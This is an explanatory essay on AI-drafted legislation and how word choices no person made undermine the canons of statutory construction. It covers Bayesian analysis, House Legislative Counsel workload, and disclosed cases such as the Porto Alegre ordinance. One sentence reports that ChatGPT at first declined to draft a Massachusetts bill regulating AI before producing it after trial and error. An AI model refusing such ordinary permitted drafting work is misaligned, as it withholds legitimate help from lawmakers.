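# AI-drafted legislation and the canons of statutory construction

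## Canons of construction and the claim that wording is deliberate

Canons of construction are rules of thumb that courts use to interpret the wording of legal texts, including statutes, the written laws that legislatures pass. Several canons rest on the assumption that legislatures choose their words deliberately and use them consistently. Since 2023, some people who draft bills have used language models, AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that produce text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. When such a bill becomes law, a court may draw conclusions from a word choice that no person made.

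Take a short invented bill:

> Section 1. No person may bring a vehicle into a city park after dark.
>
> Section 2. A person who leaves a motor vehicle in a city park overnight must pay a fine of $100.
>
> Section 3. The parks department may remove any vehicle that it finds in a city park after dark.

The word "vehicle" alone leaves open whether a woman who rides her bicycle through the park at nine on a winter evening has broken section 1. But section 2 uses "motor vehicle", so the legislature evidently knew how to name the narrower class, and a court could well infer that plain "vehicle" covers more, including bicycles.

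Now suppose that a council member asked a chatbot for a bill to keep cars out of parks at night, asked it in a separate conversation for a rule on overnight parking, and pasted the second answer under the first. The word "motor" is there because the second answer happened to contain it. The inference against the cyclist is as easy to draw as before, but the difference in wording that supports it is now accidental.

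### The presumptions about wording

In the Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, the attorney Valerie Brannon sorts the canons into two groups. Substantive canons are presumptions for or against certain outcomes, such as the rule that a court should resolve an ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Semantic canons are presumptions about how people use language, and the three at issue here belong to that group:

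- Under the surplusage canon, courts presume that every word and provision does some work, and so disfavour a reading that makes one redundant.
- Under consistent usage, courts presume that a word means the same thing each time it appears in a statute.
- Under meaningful variation, courts presume that a legislature which changes its wording means something different.

All three canons count against the cyclist. Under meaningful variation, "vehicle" is wider than "motor vehicle". Consistent usage gives "vehicle" the same wide meaning in section 3, so the department may take her bicycle away. And if "vehicle" already meant only motor vehicles, the word "motor" in section 2 would add nothing, which the surplusage canon disfavours. These canons reflect a wider practice of reading an Act as one coherent text, which lawyers call the whole-act rule.

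Courts that apply the canons of consistent usage and meaningful variation explicitly assume that Congress repeats or changes a phrase intentionally. Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, traces the surplusage canon to the same idea, that Congress "chooses words meaningfully". None of these canons is a fixed rule, because the rest of the text can rebut the presumption. For example, a heading such as "Motor traffic" over all three sections might be enough to spare the cyclist.

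A judge's theory of interpretation partly determines how far the judge will follow the presumptions. Textualists think courts should apply the meaning a reasonable reader would find in the enacted words, not what lawmakers privately intended. Purposivists think courts should read a statute to carry out the purpose for which the legislature passed it. Under intentionalism, an older approach, judges look to what the lawmakers actually had in mind.

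Stein (2022), in *Probabilism in Legal Interpretation*, applies textualism, intentionalism and purposivism to the classroom rule "no vehicles in parks". A textualist looks for what people ordinarily called a vehicle when the rule passed. An intentionalist who finds credible evidence that the drafters were thinking only of cars will limit the rule to cars, even if the dictionary definition is broader. A purposivist who learns that the aim was to protect the environment will tend to limit it to vehicles that burn fossil fuel.

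Textualism and purposivism dominate American courts today. As Brannon explains, followers of both accept that nobody can usually know what the legislature actually intended for the precise case in court, and they construct an objective intent instead. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve, and are more willing to consult legislative history, the record of a bill's passage in committee reports and debates. Textualists ask what a reasonable speaker of English would convey by the words.

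### Who writes a bill

Legislators seldom write the bills they vote for. A member sponsors and introduces the bill, but the first text often comes from the member's staff, or from a lobbyist or other outside group with an interest in the subject. Legislative counsel, the non-partisan lawyers a legislature employs to turn policy ideas into bill text, then draft or redraft it. In the US House of Representatives, the Office of Legislative Counsel does this work. Gizmodo describes its staff as "mostly lawyers who format and draft laws".

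Language models are now used in the early stages of drafting legislation. Stan (2026) reported in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* that congressional staff were using Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation, and one staffer told Politico that outside organisations were doing the same. AI-assisted drafting means writing bill text with a language model, whether or not a person later revises it.

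After drafting, a committee may amend the bill. In Congress, both chambers must pass the same text, and the President must sign it or Congress must override the veto. Members can propose amendments, but on final passage each member votes yes or no on the whole text, and that vote gives legal force to every word, whoever supplied it.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes a clear case from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In November 2023, councillor Ramiro Rosário disclosed that ChatGPT had written an act adopted by the city's 35-member council, working from a 49-word prompt. He had kept this quiet before the vote because he thought the council would otherwise never have voted on the proposal.

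Rabanos and Spaić borrow a distinction from the legal theorist Marcin Matczak, who separates three things a lawmaker may intend: that the words have a certain meaning, that the text become law, and that the law change something in the world. The Porto Alegre council certainly meant to make law, and presumably meant it to have effects. The intention most likely to be missing is the one about meaning, which the presumptions about wording require in enough detail to distinguish "vehicle" from "motor vehicle".

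Even before 2023, voting members often had not deliberately chosen a statute's wording. But a person usually had, such as a staffer or a lawyer in the counsel's office, and courts have long credited the legislature with that person's choices.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token it knows. The software around it picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing, including statutes, and from later training that rewards useful answers. In a provision on parking, "vehicle" and "motor vehicle" are both likely continuations because both are common in statutes, and a random draw may decide which one appears. The model is more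 likely to repeat the word used in section 1 if it has that section in front of it than if it starts a new conversation without it.

Rabanos and Spaić print a sample statute against carrying guns in public places, which they asked a long-superseded version of ChatGPT to draft in February 2024. Section 3 exempts people who hold a written exemption from the "Relevant Authority", a placeholder for the legislature to fill in. Section 4 empowers the same authority to grant exemptions but doesn't mention writing. Section 6 assigns the issuing of guidelines on those exemptions to a "Relevant State/Country Department". Under the canon of meaningful variation, a lawyer could argue that the authority and the department are different bodies and that an exemption under section 4 need not be in writing, though neither distinction seems to reflect a policy choice.

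Rabanos and Spaić conclude that such models have no intentions. Philosophers dispute this, but the courts' problem does not depend on the answer, because the presumptions concern what the legislature meant. Whether judges should ask chatbots what a law means is a separate question. Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit tried this in two concurring opinions, while Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein advise against it in *Generative Misinterpretation*.

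### A canon as evidence

A judge who infers something from a change of word is treating the change as evidence, and one can write down how strong a piece of evidence is:

strength = P(wording, if the choice was deliberate) ÷ P(wording, if it was not)

Here P stands for probability. Statisticians call this fraction the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, the wording is no help, because the same words would be equally likely whether or not the choice was deliberate. The further it rises above 1, the more the wording favours a deliberate choice. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the odds of a deliberate choice after looking at the wording equal the odds before looking at it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

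Perry's *Strained Interpretations* applies this method to English cases, including *Wills v Bowley*, decided by the House of Lords in 1982. A constable had arrested a woman for using obscene language to the annoyance of others, and in the struggle she kicked and bit the police. The trial court acquitted her of the language offence because her words had not annoyed anyone. Her lawyers then argued that the arrest had been unlawful, since the Town Police Clauses Act 1847 gave constables power to arrest a person who "commits" the offence but did not mention a person they reasonably believed had committed it.

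Perry supposes that Parliament would certainly have used such words if it meant only actual offenders, and had a 10% chance of using them if it also meant people reasonably believed to be offenders, so the likelihood ratio is 10 in the woman's favour. But Perry puts the prior probability of the narrow meaning at only 5%, because it would have left constables liable for every arrest that a court later found mistaken. Multiplying the prior odds of 5 to 95 by 10 gives 10 to 19, or about a 35% chance that Parliament intended the narrow meaning, which the words most naturally suggest. A majority of the Lords adopted the wider reading.

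The 10% is the chance that Parliament left the words out by oversight or because it thought them too obvious to state. Perry remarks that drafting standards were lower in 1847. Drafting quality therefore affects the calculation through the denominator, and so does AI-assisted drafting.

The cyclist example can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose that when a legislature means a difference, its bill changes the word 90% of the time. Suppose also that when it means no difference, the word still changes in 5% of carefully edited drafts and 40% of spliced drafts, which someone has pasted together from several answers or sources. The likelihood ratio is then 90 ÷ 5 = 18 for edited drafts and 90 ÷ 40 = 2.25 for spliced ones. The last column of the table shows what a judge would conclude after starting with a 20% chance, before noticing the change of word, that the legislature meant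 "vehicle" to reach beyond motor vehicles.

| Kind of draft (all figures invented) | Needless change of word | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the difference is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carefully edited | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| Spliced | 40% | 2.25 | 36% |
| Unknown, where one draft in five is spliced | 12% | 7.5 | 65% |

If the judge asks only which reading is more probable, the cyclist loses if the draft was edited and wins if it was spliced, even though the words are identical. The third row is closer to a real court's position, because a published statute doesn't show how its drafters put it together. In that row, the presence of some spliced bills weakens the inference for all bills, including those that a careful lawyer wrote by hand.

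The same figures also bear on consistent usage, the presumption that a repeated word keeps the same meaning. In edited drafts, the word stays the same 95% of the time if the legislature intends no difference in meaning and 10% of the time if it does, a ratio of 9.5. In spliced drafts, the figures are 60% and 10%, a ratio of 6. Careless assembly therefore weakens this presumption by about a third, while it weakens the presumption of meaningful variation by seven eighths. On these assumptions, judges who worry about AI-assisted drafting have more reason to distrust a change of word than a repeated one.

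The effect could go in either direction. A model that holds strictly to defined terms might make a needless change in only 1% of drafts, and the ratio would then be 90, far better than the careful human editor's. The numerator can also change. A model asked to tidy a bill might replace "motor vehicle" with "vehicle" for uniformity and erase a distinction that the sponsor wanted. If that happened to half of the intended distinctions, the bill would mark only 45% of them, and the ratio for an edited draft would fall from 18 to 9. The same reasoning applies to the surplusage canon, where the ratio compares how often drafters add a word to convey meaning with how often they add it as padding.

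Legal scholars differ on where the canons belong in such a calculation. Perry places the linguistic canons in the prior odds, as instructions to courts to treat certain meanings as improbable from the start. Perry thinks courts need these instructions because people tend to overweight new evidence and underweight background odds. The presumptions about wording fit more naturally in the likelihood ratio, since each concerns how probable certain words are under a given intention. Stein comes close to this view when he asks judges to determine how probable it is that the drafters chose their wording to communicate each possible meaning, and to adopt the most probable meaning. Stein, who sits on the Supreme Court of Israel, reports deciding cases this way, with word choices in parallel statutes as part of the evidence.

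Few judges would put numbers on any of this. Perry accepts that courts do not reason in openly Bayesian terms, and notes that the Court of Appeal for England and Wales rejected such methods for other evidence in *R v T*. The calculation shows what a judge's inference depends on, but it applies only to judges who rely on a canon because it describes how legislatures write. Some judges defend the canons on other grounds, such as that they are stable conventions that let Congress and the courts predict each other. Chen (2025), in *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?*, goes further and doubts that findings about people's dominant habits of speech can ever settle which of two rival canons a court should follow.

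## How AI-written text gets into a bill

A needless change of word in a first draft does no harm if someone removes it before the vote. How far AI-assisted drafting weakens the presumptions about wording therefore depends on who reads the text before it becomes law, and how closely. In the US Congress, specialist lawyers review some bills line by line, while others get no legal review.

### The first draft

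A member's staff or an outside group may now use a chatbot to start drafting a bill. Both chambers of Congress let staff use chatbots for official work. In 2025 the House bought 6,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and about half are in use, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. One Republican aide said he writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot, but the licence figures don't show how many staffers use it to draft legislation.

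House guidance forbids staff from using AI to finalise legislation, so a person should be the last to handle the text. But each office polices itself. Most staffers who spoke to the Post said they did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had disciplined someone for breaking them.

A finished draft usually contains little evidence that a chatbot helped write it. In the summer of 2026, however, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill with a summary that revealed its source. A staffer had pasted the summary straight from Claude, including a timestamp and the words "Claude responded". Luna said that AI had written only the summary. Gizmodo reported that in an earlier post, which she deleted, she had seemed to confirm that her office had also used it to edit a bill.

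### Legislative counsel

The text normally goes from the member's office to legislative counsel. According to Cross and Gluck (2023), the House and Senate counsel's offices draft most federal legislation. Their review is the main point at which a lawyer with no stake in the policy reads every word.

In August 2026 Politico's Owen Dahlkamp reported that AI was overloading the House office that writes legislation, based on interviews with eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* describes his findings in detail. Four congressional staffers involved in drafting said that AI use was becoming routine in the House. A person who has advised the office on the technology said its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it themselves. The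 officials described mistakes in tax terms, definitions and citations.

The claim about repair time comes from one anonymous source, and nobody has published timings. Warren Burke, who heads the office, made a weaker claim in testimony in March 2026. He wrote that text from outside entities, "human or computer", often takes significantly longer to review and revise, and that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload".

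Burke had explained the difficulty a year earlier, at a roundtable that the House published as Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation* (2025). When a lobbyist's draft arrives, he said, the lawyers must work out what it does, then check that it carries out the policy of the member, who is their client, and not just the lobbyist's. That can mean reverse-engineering the text. He feared what would happen if 30,000 AI drafts arrived.

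The difference between repairing a bill and drafting one also matters for the canons, because a lawyer writing from scratch has to choose each term, while a lawyer repairing someone else's bill looks for problems and has little reason to change a phrase that works. A stray "motor vehicle" in a parking provision works, so it is more likely to survive repair than to appear in a draft the lawyer wrote alone.

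The office has limited time for either job. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, given to House appropriators in April 2025, reports that the office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments during the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). Members introduced only 10,564 bills, so the lawyers wrote nearly three for each one introduced. Bills and amendments together come to about 760 for each of the 68 attorneys on staff in 2024.

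Those attorneys are also newer to the work. Between 2018 and April 2025, the office grew from 47 attorneys to 73, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1 and the share with 30 or more years of service fell from 19% to 9%. By Burke's 2026 testimony, there were 78 attorneys, and 58% of them had served for less than a decade. Hiring should shorten the queue, but for now the experienced drafters must also train the recruits, which Burke told the roundtable can take years in a field such as health finance.

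### The formatting-only track

In early 2025 the office began offering a service in which staff only convert a client's finished text into the House's electronic format. Burke told the roundtable that neither a lawyer nor a paralegal reads these bills, and that their quality would suffer. He reasoned that members want different things from different bills. He compared full drafting to fine dining and said that some clients "want Taco Bell", since they introduce a bill to make a point and do not expect it to become law.

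Representative Mike Carey remarked that such bills would not pass. Representative Joseph Morelle answered that he would not assume so, and asked whether the office could print them on paper of a different colour. Burke said no, because confidentiality prevents the office from revealing which bills took the formatting track. A judge could not find out from the office whether a lawyer had ever edited a statute's original text.

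Carey is right about most bills. Hugh Halpern, director of the Government Publishing Office, which prints them, told the roundtable that nine out of ten introduced measures see no further action of their own. But their text can still end up in a bill that advances. According to another remark at the roundtable, drafters prepare many bills so that a member can easily turn them into amendments to such a bill.

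Halpern's proofreaders are a further but limited safeguard. They notice a name with two spellings or a sum with the wrong number of digits, and they send the question back to the sponsor. The backlog had exceeded 1,000 measures in most weeks of that year, so Halpern asked for permission to let members skip proofreading at introduction for bills that legislative counsel had drafted. He conceded that this would lower quality.

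### Committee, floor and Code

Burke hoped that committees, which traditionally decide which bills deserve further work, would catch what the formatting track let through. For tax legislation, the committee stage once gave strong assurance that the words reflected a choice. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the process under Ward Hussey, the principal tax drafter in the House for much of the postwar period. Members and staff first settled the policy in a "conceptual markup", without any bill text. Hussey then questioned the staff about consequences and alternatives before he and a colleague, John Buckley, wrote the provision.

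The House Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxation, gave up purely conceptual markups in the mid-1990s and began requiring legislative language beforehand. Outside groups sent more proposals, and more people helped shape the text. Drafting with a chatbot is the extreme case of writing the text first, because a complete provision exists before anyone has discussed what it should do. If the committee then debates only the parts that interest it, the other distinctions in the text go through unexamined. TaxProf Blog also describes a better possibility, in which staff question and revise repeatedly with a model and so recover part of what Hussey's sessions supplied.

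The House has one automated check at this stage. Its Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change the US Code, the official arrangement of federal statutes by subject, and returns an error when it cannot place a change with confidence. It can expose an amendment aimed at the wrong paragraph, but it cannot determine whether a drafter who wrote "grant" in one place and "award" in another meant two different things.

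Legal review is thinnest on the floor, where large amounts of text arrive late. The defence authorisation bill for 2025 had 1,008 pages when it left the Armed Services Committee. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338 of them, and the bill that passed had 1,484 pages. Nearly a third of the final text was added after the committee finished its work. Burke described the season for this bill as an emergency in which the whole office helps, including lawyers who know nothing about defence law. Members tell the office their top ten or twenty amendments, and the lawyers concentrate on those.

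This pressure predates ChatGPT. More than three years before its release, Burke's predecessor, Wade Ballou, told the House that deadlines for the Rules Committee and the floor were making it very difficult for attorneys to review proposed language adequately (Ballou 2019, *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel*).

After the President signs a bill, lawyers in the House's Office of the Law Revision Counsel sort the new law into the US Code, which again changes the text around each provision. An editor may therefore have decided which provisions appear next to each other, and this matters to a judge who compares wording across statutes.

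| Stage in the House | Who handles the text | Does a lawyer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Member's staff or an outside group | Not necessarily |
| Legislative counsel, full service | Attorneys who specialise in the subject | Yes |
| Legislative counsel, formatting only | Technical staff | No |
| Printing | Proofreaders | No |
| Committee | Members and committee staff, often with counsel | Depends on the committee |
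| Floor amendments | Members' offices and whichever attorneys are free | Often in haste |
| Placement in the US Code | Law Revision Counsel | Yes, but after the vote |

### What the request figures show

Press accounts of the AI problem often cite a 72% rise in requests to the House office. The figure is accurate, but it comes from Burke's April 2025 testimony, in which he compared only the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, which opened in January 2025, with the first 60 days of the previous Congress. Gizmodo's article described it as a rise between 2023 and 2025 and left out the 60-day window. In his March 2026 testimony, Burke compared the first 13 months of each Congress, and the rise was 5.7%.

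Subtracting the shorter period's figures from the longer period's gives the figures for the time in between, if the office counted requests the same way both times.

| Requests to the House office | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
| Remainder of the first 13 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

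After the opening rush, members made slightly fewer requests than their predecessors had, so the early surplus of 2,352 shrank to 1,260 by the end of the period. A likely explanation is that offices sent in requests earlier than they otherwise would have, for instance by reviving bills from the previous Congress in the first weeks.

Neither number measures AI use. Burke did not attribute the early surge to chatbots, and in the spring of 2025 he spoke of a flood of AI drafts as something that might happen. House members also introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–2016 Congress and 9,709 in the 2021–2022 Congress, and nearly all of that increase came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. AI could be making each request harder without increasing the number of requests, and request counts would not show that.

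Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on. This is reassuring about whole bills but is weak evidence about individual sentences. A long bill drafted by people could still contain an AI-written definition, and the inference against the cyclist needs only a single stray word. Politico's reporters would also have had trouble finding such a definition. A staffer told them that people who use AI tend not to mention it because it still feels taboo. So nobody has shown that a federal statute already contains AI-written wording, but it would be hard to rule out.

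### Three disclosed cases

Below the federal level, sponsors have openly said that they used a chatbot. The Porto Alegre ordinance had the least human involvement. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, asked ChatGPT for a measure to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. ChatGPT produced a complete proposal with a statement of reasons, which he says he submitted unchanged. By his account, it included ideas he had not asked for, such as a 30-day deadline for the city to replace the meter. The council passed the ordinance unanimously in October 2023, and it was already in force when he disclosed ChatGPT's role. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, first called the episode a dangerous precedent and later said that such drafting would become a trend.

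If a resident sued over the deadline, a court looking for the council's reasons for choosing 30 days would find none from before the text was drafted. But Rosário read the number and kept it, and his colleagues voted for it.

In Arizona, ChatGPT wrote one definition in House Bill 2394, which lets a candidate or a resident ask a court to declare that a recording is a "digital impersonation", or deepfake. The bill's sponsor, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican representative and lawyer, said he had struggled with the technical terminology and asked ChatGPT to define a deepfake. Governor Katie Hobbs signed the bill in May 2024.

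A single definition can matter a great deal because it fixes what every later use of the term covers. If a defendant argued that a qualifying word in the definition must exclude a certain kind of recording, the argument would rest on the presumption that the legislature put the word there for a reason. Here, the sponsor has said he turned to ChatGPT because he did not know how to define the term himself. But he is a lawyer who chose to put the answer in his bill, and the definition went through the same committees and votes as the rest of the bill.

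In January 2023, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold, a Democrat, filed a bill whose title began "An Act drafted with the help of ChatGPT". It would have regulated large generative models by requiring their operators to register with the state's attorney general and build in a watermark against plagiarism. ChatGPT at first declined to draft the bill, but after some trial and error it produced a text that Finegold considered about 70% finished. His office completed the draft, and the bill did not become law. Had it passed, judges would have known from the title that a chatbot helped write it, but not which words the chatbot wrote.

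All three sponsors wanted people to know they had used AI, and two of them were making a point about the technology. McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how Ted Lieu, a member of Congress from California, did the same in 2023 with a resolution on AI that ChatGPT wrote. The resolution only expressed support for Congress's attention to the subject. These cases show what is possible, but they are a poor guide to ordinary use, which sponsors have no reason to announce.

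### State legislatures and federal agencies

Everyday use of AI is easiest to see in states where lawmakers have few or no staff. Amber Hulse, a Republican in the South Dakota Senate, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation. Her legislature gives members no full-time staff. Many state legislatures have no policy on AI. In California, a lawmaker has proposed a constitutional amendment against AI drafting, according to WCBE's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026).

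Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, uses models less directly in producing the final text. She told McQue that she uploads draft language to review particular provisions and get suggested revisions. She also used models to study how other states protect the data they hold. That research led her to a California law and then to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, before she introduced a bill based on that law. She said that afterwards she checks what she has developed with another person.

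Priestley worries that a lobbyist could ask a chatbot for an amendment and hand it to a committee chair, who might put it into a bill without sending it to legislative counsel. The state could then enact words that no lawyer had read. She knew of no instance of this. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, is less worried. He points out that interns aged about 20 already write a lot of legislation, that AI might improve on some of them, and that senior staff and members review the first drafts anyway. His argument holds where that review takes place, but the amendment Priestley describes would skip it.

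Federal agencies have also started using AI to draft regulations, which courts read with many of the same canons they apply to statutes. McQue reports that the Trump administration was planning to draft transportation regulations with Google's Gemini, and that the Department of Education was experimenting with AI-assisted drafting. In July 2025 Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, ordered state agencies to use software from a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, to find rules they could cut or simplify. Vulcan's platform can also generate proposed statutory text with citations. McQue lists the Department of Education among the company's users, but Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied this in a comment under the article.

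## How human drafters choose words: surveys and drafting manuals

AI-assisted drafting can weaken the presumptions about wording only to the extent that they already fitted human drafting. Researchers have tested this fit mainly by surveying congressional staff about how they work. Most of the drafters surveyed try to give a term one meaning throughout an Act. But drafters also repeat themselves on purpose, and few expect a word to keep its meaning across statutes on unrelated subjects. Legislatures set out rules for wording and arranging bills in drafting manuals, which a few courts have used as evidence of what a drafter meant.

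### Senate Judiciary Committee counsel

For *The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (2002), Nourse and Schacter interviewed 18 people who drafted for the Senate Judiciary Committee. Sixteen were counsel on the committee's staff, and two were lawyers in the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel. They began each interview with the person's most recent drafting job and then asked whether it was typical. They did not ask for ratings or frequencies.

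The accounts varied widely, from several staffers working on a text with care to one person writing it on the Senate floor at the last minute. Staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the text, and senators seldom did. The staffers generally knew the courts' rules of interpretation but did little research on them and did not apply them systematically. They valued clear text, but time pressure and the need for compromise made some ambiguity unavoidable.

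Nourse and Schacter attribute this to the different values of courts and legislatures. Courts prize "interpretive" virtues, meaning clear wording and an awareness of how judges will read it. Legislators care more about "constitutive" virtues, meaning action and agreement. A phrase that two senators can both accept serves its purpose in the Senate even if they understand it differently. A judge who assumes that this deliberately chosen phrase has one definite meaning misunderstands why it was chosen.

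The committee was unusual. Nearly all of its staff were lawyers, with a reputation for drafting better than other committees' counsel. If they didn't work through the canons, staff elsewhere probably didn't either. They also relied less than most on professional drafters. One staffer used the legislative counsel's office "to format, not so much for substantive purposes". Legislative counsel was therefore already doing little more than formatting some committee text more than twenty years before the House began its formatting-only track.

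### Gluck and Bressman's survey of 137 drafters

The largest study is Gluck and Bressman's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013). Over five months in 2011 and 2012, they asked the same 171 questions of 137 congressional staff, almost all of them lawyers responsible for drafting. Sixty-seven worked in the House and 70 in the Senate. Fifty-four worked for Democrats and 52 for Republicans, and 31 were non-partisan, including 28 from the two chambers' legislative counsel offices. The sample covered 26 committees. Gluck and Bressman interviewed everyone orally, 41 of them by telephone, and invited comments on any question, receiving more than 4,000.

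| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Knew the surplusage canon by name | 62% |
| Said that it only sometimes applies | 45% |
| Said that it rarely applies | 18% |
| Agreed that a term should keep one meaning within a section | about 96% |
| Agreed that a term should keep one meaning throughout an Act | more than 93% |
| Thought omnibus bills less likely than single-subject bills to be internally consistent | 74% |
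| Said that drafters often or always intend a term to keep one meaning across statutes on unrelated subjects | 9% |

Eighteen percent of respondents volunteered an explanation for redundancy, and two reasons recurred. Drafters add overlapping words out of caution, to "capture the universe" of cases, and for political reasons, because a senator, a constituent or a lobbyist may insist on a particular phrase before supporting the bill. In one bill covering "medical service providers", drafters had to add "hospitals" to satisfy interested parties, although hospitals provide medical services. Gluck and Bressman stress that respondents described such additions even in short statutes and within single sections, so a bill's length does not explain them.

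The hospital example shows how the surplusage canon can mislead a court. Suppose that another section of the same statute mentions only "medical service providers". If that phrase already included hospitals, the word "hospitals" in the first section would be redundant. A court that followed the canon might therefore hold that the second section excludes hospitals, even though the drafters added the word to make sure that the statute covered them. They chose the word deliberately, but for reassurance rather than to mark a difference in meaning. Careful human drafters thus already raise the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing an extra word when it adds no meaning. Chatbots that pad lists add to this problem, which lobbyists had already created.

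Respondents agreed that consistent wording is a goal but doubted that Congress achieves it. Several described committees as "islands" that communicate little while drafting separate parts of the same statute. Congress also increasingly combines many committees' work in omnibus bills. Gluck and Bressman open their article with an imagined judge who must interpret the word "work", which appears several times in a statute that seven committees drafted in parts. Under the usual presumption, the word would have one meaning throughout, though no drafter could have ensured this.

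The low figure for unrelated statutes concerns the whole-code rule, which extends the whole-act rule from one Act to the rest of the statute book. The figure need not conflict with the Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter*, which requires drafters to relate each new measure to earlier ones so as to produce, as far as practicable, "a consistent body of law". Two statutes can work together without using their words in the same sense. For example, "employee" may cover different people in a tax Act and a safety Act, and neither Act interferes with the other as long as each defines the term.

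Gluck and Bressman class the surplusage canon and consistent usage as "rejected" canons, which drafters know but do not reliably follow. Other canons describe what drafters do even though few know them by name. Under *noscitur a sociis*, for example, courts read a word in a list in the light of its neighbours. Some 85% of respondents did not recognise the name, yet 71% said that the items in a statutory list always or often relate to one another. Whether drafters have heard of a canon is therefore a poor guide to whether it describes what they do. Likewise, a language model's ability to recite a canon on request is a poor guide to how it drafts.

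Gluck and Bressman's charts of the textual canons include consistent usage but not meaningful variation. A drafter can use every term consistently and still use synonyms. If "vehicle" and "motor vehicle" both mean cars every time they appear, each term keeps one meaning throughout, but a court that infers a difference between them is wrong. So the figure of more than 93% does not directly support meaningful variation, the presumption that careless assembly damages most.

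Part II of Bressman and Gluck's *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2014) draws on the same interviews. Respondents repeatedly volunteered that Congress's organisation, staffing and procedures shape the details of a statute more than the courts' rules do. Still, 81% said that the Supreme Court's consistent application of a rule did or would affect their drafting.

### Professional drafting since the 1970s

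A court could answer that such problems date from a time when Congress drafted less professionally. Shobe (2014), in *Intertemporal Statutory Interpretation and the Evolution of Legislative Drafting*, argues that federal drafting improved greatly over the previous forty years. In early 2011 he interviewed seven people: three committee staffers, two House legislative counsel and two members of the legal division of the Congressional Research Service. He also drew on published records and his 2010 internship in the House counsel's office.

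Those records show that between 1975 and 2011 the House office grew from 14 lawyers to 47 and the Senate office from 11 to 35. One lawyer once handled all the House's defence bills, but eight did by the time of the interviews. Shobe also searched the volumes of enacted federal laws for defined terms and for sections that set out exceptions.

| Federal public laws | 1973 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 1,086 | 3,496 |
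| Defined terms | 285 | 1,435 |
| Defined terms per 100 pages | 26 | 41 |
| Exception sections | 9 | 126 |
| Exception sections per 100 pages | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The number of defined terms grew fivefold, but much of that growth came from longer laws. The number per page rose by a little over half. This increase reflects the practice the lawyers described to Shobe. They ask what a staffer wants an unclear word to cover and then encourage the staffer to define it in the bill. Their cautionary example was a Nebraska law that let parents leave a "child" at a hospital without fear of prosecution. The legislature had newborns in mind but did not define the word, and parents from around the country came to Nebraska to leave children of all ages, including teenagers.

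A court does not need to presume the meaning of a term that the legislature has defined. But the number of definitions does not measure how consistently the rest of the text uses the defined terms, or how often drafters used two undefined words for one thing. Shobe's figures are good evidence of greater effort and expertise, but only indirect evidence that wording became more consistent.

Everyone Shobe interviewed who had taken part in drafting agreed that bills are rarely written from scratch. Drafters look for earlier bills and reuse their structure, wording and definitions, so they do not choose every word themselves. Good drafting spreads this way, and a court has some reason to read the copy as it read the original. But when a drafter takes two provisions from different sources, a difference in wording between them may reflect only their different origins. Human drafters were combining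 existing text long before chatbots, though professionals had usually worked on that text.

An entire bill can also be redundant. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, members of Congress wanted to ban employees of the agency that regulated offshore drilling from accepting gifts from the companies they oversaw. Legislative counsel pointed out that other statutes already prohibited this. Members introduced a bill anyway to show that they were acting.

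Shobe proposes that courts adjust their methods to the period in which Congress drafted a statute, an approach he calls intertemporal interpretation. He thinks the whole-act rule is realistic for statutes from the late 1990s onwards, when the counsel's offices were better staffed, and doubtful for older ones. In an omnibus bill, he would apply the rule within each part that one group of drafters wrote, but not across unrelated parts. He would be wary of comparing statutes from different subject areas, because drafters specialise.

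The same reasoning could count against newer statutes. Shobe's confidence depends on the amount and quality of professional review, and his interviewees told him that almost all House counsel stayed for more than 25 years. The office's lawyers are now far less experienced and review text that outsiders may have generated with a model. If review weakens, a court that follows Shobe should give the canons less weight when it interprets newer statutes.

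### Tax counsel writing for experts

Tax law has had the most specialised drafters of any field. Oei and Osofsky (2019) interviewed government counsel who had taken part in tax legislation over four decades for *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting*, the first in-depth empirical study of how tax drafters decide on wording. They found that experts controlled these decisions and wrote for other experts. Most of the counsel did not think phrasing or readability mattered as long as the substance was right.

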